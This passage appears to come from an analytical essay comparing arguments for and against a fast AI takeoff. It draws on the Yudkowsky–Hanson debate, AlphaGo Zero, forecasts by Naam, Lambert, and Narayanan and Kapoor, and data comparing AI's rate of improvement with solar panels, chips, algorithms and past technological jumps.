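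Byrnes calls his evidence from language models weak, says he has never trained one, and hasn't checked whether other areas of AI followed the same pattern. He expects the next approach to mature even faster than language models did because it would need less data and computing power, but this assumes he is right about what that approach will look like. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise huge profits. Deep learning's rise shows that a neglected approach can take over a field, but it took far longer than two years, so it is poor evidence that another approach could do so that quickly.

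The clearest evidence against Byrnes would be a language model that reached superintelligence. Weaker evidence would be one that founded a company and built it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, an example he gives of something he thinks language models will never do. The recent mathematical results already count somewhat against his view. He has compared language models to useful research tools such as Google, which is hard to reconcile with agents settling the Navier–Stokes question in 88 hours. He also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that no one had solved but that might have an elegant solution. A language model has since helped solve it with an inelegant proof, though a simpler one may exist.

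### Opposite readings of the same record

Both arguments fit Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of improvement equals effort divided by difficulty. Byrnes says people who expect language models to produce a fast takeoff think AI is hard to improve and getting harder, but expect effort to grow faster than the difficulty. Byrnes himself expects the difficulty to be low once the new approach arrives, so the takeoff would be sudden even if effort didn't increase.

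Patel's argument is therefore stronger if past efficiency gains have been large, and Byrnes's is stronger if they have been small. If better methods have made AI thousands of times more efficient, and researchers are still finding more, Patel's AI researchers would have plenty to work on. But gains that large would also mean that a method takes many years to mature, which weakens Byrnes's argument. Small gains would limit what Patel's AI researchers could achieve, since at 30% a year, even ten years of better methods packed into one would multiply efficiency by only about 14.

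If finding large gains would make a fast takeoff more likely, failing to find them should make it less likely, unless another argument supports a fast takeoff even if the gains are small. Someone who switches from Patel's argument to Byrnes's when the gains turn out small must also accept Byrnes's other assumptions, including a new approach that nobody has built.

The events described in these arguments could still happen one after the other. Language models might speed up research until they discovered the approach that replaced them. Byrnes doubts that they will play such a large part. He adds that it would hardly change his conclusion if they did, because he worries about how fast AI would advance after the discovery.

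### AlphaGo Zero's three days

The best-known example of a new method maturing quickly is in the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo showed that a computer could beat the world's best players. A year later the company published details of a successor, AlphaGo Zero. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days, used less computing power than the original AlphaGo and beat it by 100 games to 0.

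AlphaGo had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had begun by studying games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero did both jobs with a single network and learned entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched possible continuations, which let it choose better moves than the network could suggest alone. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those better moves directly. The better network made the next search stronger, so the cycle could repeat. AlphaGo Zero improved its play but not its training method, which people had designed.

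The result revived an argument from late 2008 between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which *The Hanson Yudkowsky AI Foom Debate* documents. Yudkowsky thought a "foom" was likely, meaning a very sudden takeoff, usually one in which a single AI system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected capable AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which many companies would supply.

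In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for a fast takeoff. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better. One laboratory had achieved this with a simpler design than before and without a network of outside suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from being nowhere near able to beat a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky's original argument had relied mostly on AI improving its own design, but he now concluded that progress could look like a fast takeoff even without that.

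Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across roughly the full range of economic work. He said computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition, but argued that most practical problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and that finding one more gave little evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. He expected the best evidence to come from how complex broadly capable systems turned out to be.

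Yudkowsky had accepted that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. He had also anticipated that Hanson's side might fall back on arguing that the wider world contains many facts AI can't learn quickly by thinking. The data shortage Tadepalli describes is much the same idea.

### What later systems have shown

Later systems support Yudkowsky's view of how far a simple design can go. DeepMind's next version, AlphaZero, mastered chess and shogi as well as Go with the same method, although it trained a separate network for each game. Language models went much further, since a single trained model can write code, translate and prove theorems. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long, and the transformer is a much more general tool than he seemed to expect soon.

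Hanson's view of the importance of human knowledge has held up better. Language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, get most of their abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies spend billions of dollars a year on more data from human experts. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially. AI researchers can do this without experts from other fields, so it may be easier to automate than Hanson's view suggests.

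No laboratory has left all the others behind. About ten weeks after OpenAI's result on Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one. That fits Hanson's expectation of many competing developers better than the idea of a single system getting far ahead, though neither result shows what would happen after AI research is fully automated.

Recent progress in mathematics is the closest match to AlphaGo Zero. Reinforcement learning lets reasoning models improve through practice as well as by imitating people. By Patel's timeline, AI went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. In both Go and mathematics, a computer can judge success with little computation and without a person's help. This is also true of some goals in AI research, such as lowering pretraining loss, but much less true of many jobs in the wider economy.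 Fast progress in Go and mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI will speed up its own research than that it will soon master everything else.

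## The case that the speed is iteration, scale and spending

Most people who doubt a fast takeoff agree that AI is improving quickly but explain the speed differently. Some focus less on AI companies than on the hospitals, law firms and factories that would have to use the companies' products. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view these doubters oppose into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of improving itself, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives.

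Someone can reject the last claim and accept the other two. Jason Crawford, a writer on technological progress, has collected history that bears only on how fast AI will transform the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also focus mainly on that question, though they have separate reasons for doubting superintelligence. Ramez Naam, Nathan Lambert and Robin Hanson mainly deny that AI itself will quickly surpass human level.

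### The rising price of progress

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology but sees no sudden explosion coming soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that these diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research. He calculates that the help AI gives to its own development is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

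On Amodei's invented curve, each further 20 percentage points costs ten times as much. A company that raises its spending fourfold in a year gains about 12 points from the extra money. If it raises spending only 2.5-fold the next year, it gains about 8, so progress slows even though its budget has grown tenfold over the two years.

Spending has been growing about this fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI) that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled annually for three more years, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year.

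The supply of chips is growing more slowly. According to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company whose computing power grows faster than that must be taking a larger share of the world's chips, which it can't do forever.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

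Spending may not explain everything, though. METR's report credited AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration (about 80%, by METR's guess). Smith notes that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before the company was due to go public. Even if METR is right, its finding only concerns the extra speed, and the pace before the acceleration could still have depended mostly on growing budgets.

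Naam says his conclusion depends on data that could change. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, he writes, and he could well be next.

### What more agents add

If AI can do research, a company could run an enormous number of AI researchers at once. In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that this would help as much as people expect. He cites data from OpenAI, where the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) used per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments run per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If each doubling of tokens had the same effect, each one added about 7% more experiments.

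The number of experiments is a crude measure, since AI might also help researchers choose better experiments. The number could have stayed low because OpenAI lacked the chips to run more. But that would support Naam's wider point, because adding AI researchers doesn't add chips.

Naam also distinguishes between speed and intelligence. Many agents working together can finish many problems sooner than a single agent. In the experiments he reviews, however, adding agents helps much less with solving harder problems, and the benefit may stop growing. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains. Naam shows the gap by extending both curves to a billion agents, which is a long extrapolation, and he admits he has less experimental data than he would like.

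Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, that these diminishing returns arise because copies of the same model tend to come up with the same ideas and need someone to direct them. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to managing three or four agents gains a lot, but few people get more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AIs that manage agents to run into the same problem.

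OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is an awkward case for both of them, because 10,000 agents settled a very hard problem. Nobody knows whether 100 agents could have done it in about a year, which is 100 times as long. If they could, the larger group only added speed, as Naam would predict. But a takeoff depends on speed. A company that could do a year of AI research in four days would progress much faster even if its agents became no cleverer, as long as the work could be split up and didn't have to wait for long training runs.

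### Patient work on data and tests

Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people misread charts of rapid AI progress. In April 2025 he argued in *State of play of AI progress* that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals. The best models typically score 0 to 5% on a new test. Companies can't train on the test itself, but they can spend thousands to millions of dollars on new data that looks practically identical, and scores soon pass 20%. Lambert thinks the steep rise shows how quickly a company can master something it has decided to work on, and that models seldom master a domain by accident.

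Much of this work is messy, with researchers looking through data, developing hunches and trying things out. While building a model called Tülu 3, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, because no score would have led an automated search to it.

Lambert contrasted this with AlphaGo, which only played Go. In 2025, he saw no sign that language models were heading for similar superhuman strength in a single domain. They have since come much closer to it in mathematics than he expected, though a computer can check results in mathematics, as it can in Go.

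In a comment under the essay, a reader who expects a rapid intelligence explosion replied that *AI 2027* already allows for messy research. In that scenario, AI that can do all the coding speeds up research only about fivefold. Without AI's help, people would then need about five more years to build AI that can do the rest, including finding new approaches and working with data. Once that AI exists, a company could run 200,000 copies at 40 times human speed on a fifth of its computing power, and research would go about 25 times as fast. This larger speed-up depends on AI learning the messy part of research, so the disagreement is mostly about how long that will take.

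By March 2026, Lambert accepted that AI was improving itself, but he expected losses along the way to prevent runaway progress. He argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that the research AI can automate is too narrow, because agents are good at raising one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He remembers great excitement during his PhD about AutoML, which used automated search to find better model designs, but says it never changed his job. He also expects people to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. He predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential", though he doesn't say on what scale. On Amodei's curve, even a straight line requires exponentially more effective compute.

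Lambert concedes more in his latest forecast, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He says it seems reasonable that AI will automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least for choosing designs and data for today's kind of model. In 2025 he had written that AI wouldn't have an easy time with "the data problem". He now expects the cost of a given level of intelligence to fall near-exponentially, perhaps faster than it has recently. But he still doubts that easier experiments will make models "dramatically different in nature".

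Lambert and Patel disagree less than it first appears. Both expect AI to do much of the research soon, and both think a lot of progress comes from persistent work on known ideas. Such work is also easier to hand over to AI than rare insights are, so Lambert's account of past progress could support either side. But Patel thinks enough small gains will lead to superintelligence, while Lambert thinks they will produce much better and cheaper versions of what already exists.

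Lambert suggested a test of who is right. If extra computing power for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would put research well ahead of serving customers. He noted in 2025 that Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips. There is now some evidence the other way in Noah Smith's introduction to Naam's first essay, where Smith quotes a report that, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, the company ranks AI that can do AI research above models that sell. But a stated priority is weaker evidence than how a company actually divides its chips, and a company that ignored its customers would soon struggle to pay for research.

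### Hanson's small innovations and his poll

Hanson reached a similar view long before language models. He expected many companies to supply the parts of a capable AI because he thought that most technological progress comes from very many small innovations, with only a few large ones, and that different people in different places find them.

This is a more direct argument against one system pulling far ahead of the world than against the whole field moving fast. Many companies could each use AI to find thousands of small improvements and copy them from one another, so that all their systems went far beyond human level within a year. That would be a fast takeoff even if Hanson were right about where the innovations came from.

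He had a separate reason for expecting slow progress. When he met experienced AI researchers, he liked to ask what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. In 2012 he reported that a typical answer was 5 to 10%, and that most researchers saw no acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Between 2012 and 2026, AI should have covered another 3.5 to 7% of the distance at the same rate. In several subfields, such as translation and theorem proving, it has covered most or all of what was left, so the timetable was wrong by centuries there. The timetable may be more accurate for robotics, which Lambert described in 2025 as "a slow grind".

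Hanson polled people he happened to meet, and "human-level" could mean something different in each subfield. The larger problem was probably extrapolating from past progress. Specialists in translation or theorem proving could judge how far their own methods had come, but a poll about each subfield's past could not predict the biggest change, when deep learning came from outside and replaced many of those methods at once.

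The success of one general approach also weakens the argument from small innovations, but doesn't refute it, because deep learning needed years of small improvements before it could do these things. Extrapolating from AI's last three years of progress in mathematics to every other field would repeat Hanson's mistake in the opposite direction.

### Adoption as a brake

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They describe this view as a worldview and their median expectation. They distinguish three steps, which are inventing methods such as large language models, turning those methods into products, and getting people to adopt the products. Each step has its own speed limit. Businesses then have to reorganise their work, and laws and habits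 have to change. A better method therefore has little effect on the economy until the slower steps catch up.

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, quotes some of their evidence. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns also slow adoption. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

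Crawford's history of the steam engine shows how long this can take. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt steam widely, and ships and railways took about a hundred. At first, the best way to power a factory with steam was to pump water uphill and let it run back down over a water wheel. Two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, because owners had to replace one central engine with a motor on each machine and then rearrange the building.

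Some of that delay came from the technology rather than from reluctant customers. Early steam engines were heavy, burned too much coal and couldn't turn a wheel smoothly, so inventors had to improve them first. If AI improved very quickly, this part of the delay would be shorter, but factories would still need rearranging. Crawford also notes that such transitions have been getting faster, from thousands of years for farming to centuries for industry. He guesses that the AI transition will take decades, and thinks sustained economic growth of more than 10% a year is possible.

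Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also holds back AI's abilities, because developers learn from seeing their products used. *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with AlphaZero and Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars have taken two decades to develop, because each stage required trials on real roads. If most valuable work resembles driving, AI can't master it much faster than it can get practice in the real world.

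They also doubt that AI can far exceed human ability at some important tasks. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests, since chance limits what anyone can achieve there. This is an argument against certain kinds of superintelligence, and it would hold in the laboratory as well as outside. But it has little bearing on AI research, because an AI that couldn't predict an election could still find a cheaper way to train its successor.

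### Companies that use their own tools

AI companies can skip most of the slow steps when they build tools for themselves. They don't have to find customers or get a regulator's approval, and a mistake may lead only to a failed experiment. Salvaggio reports that in May 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks how people use coding agents, says their use at OpenAI took off in 2026.

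Slow adoption elsewhere therefore need not slow AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where AI keeps finding better software for the chips a company already has. This would require no new factories, and AI could become dramatically more capable before the rest of society had time to prepare. Crawford could be right about the next fifty years of factories and hospitals even if this happened.

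Slow adoption could still hold AI companies back by leaving them less money for chips. Lambert describes a cycle in which they raise money, buy chips, turn the chips into revenue and start again. A smaller chip budget would matter a great deal if progress depended on another ten years of spending, as Naam's argument suggests, but it would hardly affect a takeoff that ran on existing chips and was over in months.

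Narayanan accepts part of this reply. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and says no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan doubts the discontinuity for a different reason, which does apply inside an AI company. In a note on Anthropic's own figures, he argues that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, though many people had expected output to explode a year earlier, when they imagined reaching this point, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. He expects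 a similar result in AI research, because people will still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

This forecast applies to companies that keep people involved, as Narayanan wants them to. He thinks the human bottleneck is essential for staying in control of AI, and that regulators should concentrate on research processes that run without people. A company in a close race might remove people from the process anyway. Progress would then speed up only if AI could also do the work between tasks, or if that work matters less than Narayanan believes.

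## How AI's rate of improvement compares with other technologies

The argument for a fast takeoff starts from the belief, which even Naam accepts, that AI is advancing unusually fast. Decades of records on other technologies make it possible to check this belief. Measured by the computing power needed to train a model, AI has improved much faster than solar panels or batteries and somewhat faster than computer chips. But a few other technologies improved almost as fast for a decade or two without runaway acceleration.

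### From halving times to yearly factors

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. A year contains 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 halvings, so:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

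"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, so a given amount of compute goes 2.8 times as far after a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives yearly factors from 5.3 down to 1.8. Over ten years, efficiency would multiply by about 380 at the slow end of that range and by about 17 million at the fast end. Researchers also dispute the method behind such estimates, so the true uncertainty is wider.

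Studies of cost often use a different unit. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, which is −0.50 for transistors. A transistor's cost therefore falls by about 39% a year rather than 50%, and a dollar buys e^0.50, or about 1.6, times as many transistors as it did the year before.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of image classifiers and found that by 2019, matching AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks, took 44 times less training compute. They also charted the speed of mixed-integer solvers, programs for optimisation problems such as production planning. The battery figure comes from *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), in which Anuraag Singh, Giorgio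 Triulzi and Christopher Magee predicted improvement rates from patents.

| Technology | What improved | Yearly factor | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Watts of capacity per dollar | 1.1 | 1980–2013 | Farmer and Lafond |
| Batteries and fuel cells | Performance, predicted from patents | 1.1 | 2020 estimate | Singh and colleagues |
| Transistors | Transistors per dollar | 1.6 | 38 years | Farmer and Lafond |
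| Hard disks | Storage per dollar | 1.8 | 20 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| Mixed-integer solvers | Speed on the same hardware | 1.9 | 21 years | Hernandez and Brown |
| DNA sequencing | Sequencing per dollar | 2.3 | 13 years, to about 2013 | Farmer and Lafond |
| Image classifiers | Training efficiency | 1.7 | 2012–2019 | Hernandez and Brown |
| Language models | Training efficiency | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues |
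| AI of a fixed ability | Use per dollar | About 10 | 2025 estimate | MacAskill and Moorhouse |

Language models have improved faster than DNA sequencing, but the difference is within the margin of error. Sequencing costs fell so unevenly that 13 years of data are consistent with an average yearly drop by a factor of anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.9, assuming each year's change was independent of the last. The solvers kept improving for longer, doubling in speed every 13 months for 21 years. Better software alone made them almost 700,000 times faster, while chips became about 1,500 times faster.

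### The normal pace of technology

Most technologies improve slowly. Measuring rates of improvement directly requires performance data over long periods, which exist for few fields, and earlier research had measured rates for only 30 technologies. Singh and colleagues instead sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 technologies and predicted each technology's rate from how central its patents were in the patent citation network.

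MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that the predicted rates in the published version run from 2% a year, for mechanical treatments for hair removal and wrinkles, to 216%, for a group of systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year. Most of the technologies that improve faster than computer chips are software.

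AI is software too, so we would expect it to improve faster than solar panels. By these predictions, the fastest-improving software improves even faster than the training efficiency of language models. A rate of 216% means roughly threefold growth a year if it is an ordinary percentage, and almost ninefold if it is an exponent, as it is in the equation in Singh and colleagues' paper. But Singh told MIT News that long-run measurements of software performance have rarely, if ever, been made, so the fastest predictions are also the hardest to check.

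Farmer and Lafond tested whether a technology's past rate of improvement predicts its future rate. For 53 technologies whose costs were clearly falling, they picked various past dates and forecast later costs from the trend of the preceding few years. The trends usually continued, and the breaks were too small and rare to make forecasting useless.

Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved fastest also improved most erratically. If AI followed the same pattern, its yearly gain in training efficiency would fall between about 1.3-fold and 6.4-fold in two years out of three, even if the underlying trend never changed. This is an extrapolation, since none of those technologies improved as fast as AI. Still, it is a reason not to treat one very fast year as strong evidence that the trend has sped up.

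A steady trend doesn't show what causes it. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws of falling costs on data from 62 technologies. Under a general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts by a small margin, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found it only slightly ahead.

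Moore's law and Wright's law give such similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every two years and cost halves every four. These data fit both Moore's law, as a halving every four years, and Wright's law, as a 29% fall with each doubling of total production. The forecasts would differ only if production grew more slowly. Wright's law predicts that cost would then fall more slowly too, while Moore's law predicts that it would still halve every four years.

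AI training efficiency has also risen while spending on AI has multiplied, so the trend alone doesn't show whether efficiency would keep rising on a flat budget. A takeoff that ran on existing chips would depend on efficiency gains continuing without that growth in spending.

### Other kinds of software

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

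About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. In these fast-improving families, the number of steps the first algorithm needed grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and someone later found an algorithm that avoided this. For example, building the best possible search tree took exponential time until 1971. That year, Donald Knuth found a much faster method, and two other researchers found an even faster one.

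Gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the size of the problem. With a thousand pieces of data, the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year, and only 18% of families improved faster than hardware. With a billion, the median was 28%, and 43% of families improved faster than hardware. The scale-dependent improvements in AI are similar, because a better method is worth more to a company with a larger budget.

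Improvements on these problems were also rare, averaging only 1.44 per algorithm family after the first algorithm, and the rate of improvement fell in the decades after the 1970s. Some algorithms had already reached the mathematical limit. Training a neural network has no such known limit, and its results are approximate, so AI may not follow the same pattern.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) examined practical programs, including those that play chess, factor large numbers and simulate physics. Better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much to their improvement as better hardware did, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year. Chess programs, for instance, gained around 50 points a year on the standard rating scale for four decades, and roughly half of that gain came from hardware.

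Ho and colleagues describe a direct comparison of software and hardware progress. Researchers ran logic-solving programs from 2019 on 1999 hardware, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

Algorithms and hardware improve at surprisingly similar rates. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore without faster computers. If that is right, AI software would improve more slowly without a growing supply of chips.

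AI looks typical of computing in that it relies on both better methods and better hardware, but its progress is at the fast end. According to Ho and colleagues, algorithmic progress in other fields is often equivalent to doubling computing power every one to two years, or multiplying it by 1.4 to 2 each year. Their estimate for language models is 2.8 times a year.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

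Depending on the measure, AI improves more slowly than solar panels or faster than any other technology in the table. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled every ten years, or grew 7% a year. They also combined results from thousands of machine learning tests into an index, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, or grew about 1.3-fold a year. Ho estimates that training efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of AI a dollar buys rises about tenfold a year.

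Efficiency and price can improve by different amounts on the same task. Entrants in the DawnBench competition cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that better algorithms had reduced the operations needed for that accuracy only tenfold. Cheaper cloud computing, better chips and fuller use of those chips also lowered the cost.

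A falling price doesn't show how much the best product has improved. Distilled AI models, for example, can make AI cheaper without making the best models better. This matters little for solar panels, because a watt is the same in any year. But even in hardware, what counts as one unit can change over time. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early one sold separately.

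Young technologies often improve faster than mature ones. The inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The 10% yearly decline after 1980 accounts for a factor of about 27, so the price must have fallen by about 17% a year before then. For the same reason, comparing AI's first decade of deep learning with 38 years of transistors is biased in AI's favor.

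People also tend to measure whatever is improving fastest. Grace gives an example from programs that solve logic problems. Their performance improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, where organisers choose the problems in advance, but progress was much faster in surveys whose problems were chosen afterwards.

The solvers in the table may be another case. The head of a company that sells them designed the benchmark, and Hernandez and Brown know of no related field with greater measured progress over the period. In a different comparison, cited by Ho and colleagues, such solvers became 50 times faster on the same hardware over roughly two decades, or about 1.2-fold a year. That figure understates the progress, because many problems that previously couldn't be solved became easy.

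The best-known rates of AI improvement come from language models, one of the fastest-moving branches of AI. A rate that also covered slower branches, such as robotics, would be lower.

### The effort behind each rate

Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept adding researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports this as a fall in research productivity of about 6.8% a year. At that rate, an 18-fold rise in researchers takes a little over 40 years. Over that period, chip density would have doubled about 20 times and the number of researchers just over four times, or about five doublings of density for each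 doubling of researchers.

AI's inputs have grown much faster. According to figures collected by Hernandez and Brown, investment in AI through startups, public offerings and acquisitions grew 32% a year, from $12 billion in 2012 to $63 billion in 2018. The training efficiency of image classifiers doubled about five and a half times in the seven years to 2019. If investment kept growing at the same rate through 2019, it doubled almost three times in those seven years, so efficiency doubled about twice for each doubling of investment.

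This comparison is crude because investment isn't the same as research staff, and investors were paying for far more than image classifiers. But the comparison doesn't suggest that ideas are unusually easy to find in AI. AI's efficiency rose faster than chip density partly because the effort behind it rose faster too.

Computing power has grown fastest. The compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about eightfold a year. More recently, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year.

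Some of this growth comes from AI taking a larger share of the computer industry. Douglas and Verstyuk report that revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

Douglas and Verstyuk also estimate what people and computers each contribute to AI research, using a standard equation from economics:

output = A × (computing power)^0.2 × (number of researchers)^0.8

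A stands for everything else that affects productivity. The exponent of 0.8 on the number of researchers comes from the share of research organisations' output that goes to pay staff. If staff numbers stayed the same and computing power doubled every two years, output would double every ten years, which matches the growth in papers and patents. Ten times as many researchers would raise output 6.3-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for ten times the computing power.

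Those numbers would be evidence for a fast takeoff if they applied to AI researchers, because adding researchers would matter far more than adding chips. But the exponent depends on how an organisation divides its spending. At an AI company that spends much more on computing than on salaries, the same method would give computing the larger exponent.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Average rates can hide abrupt advances. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends in technologies where such jumps seemed likely. It measured each jump by how many years early it came relative to the previous trend. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

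By 2020, AI Impacts had found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. They affected 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32%. The share among all technologies is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those met a stricter standard, the share would be 8%.

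The largest jumps have different causes. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The German army's Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles high, may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted one.

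Some jumps came from steady progress that passed a threshold. Aeroplanes flew faster and further every year after 1903, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The record speed then rose to about four times that of the fastest liners. AI could produce a similar jump in research once it can do the work between tasks, which Narayanan expects people to keep doing.

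A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new kind of material raised it by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate would have, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

Progress in AI itself looked smoother. AI Impacts found no sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition when AlexNet appeared, even though AlexNet changed the course of the field. However, the image recognition trend was based on only two years, and the investigation ended before the recent advances in language models.

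### Has any industry run away?

Grace found that the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing at an increasing rate, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. In the 1850s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the SS Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds, lost money for years and was too large for the usual methods of repair. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

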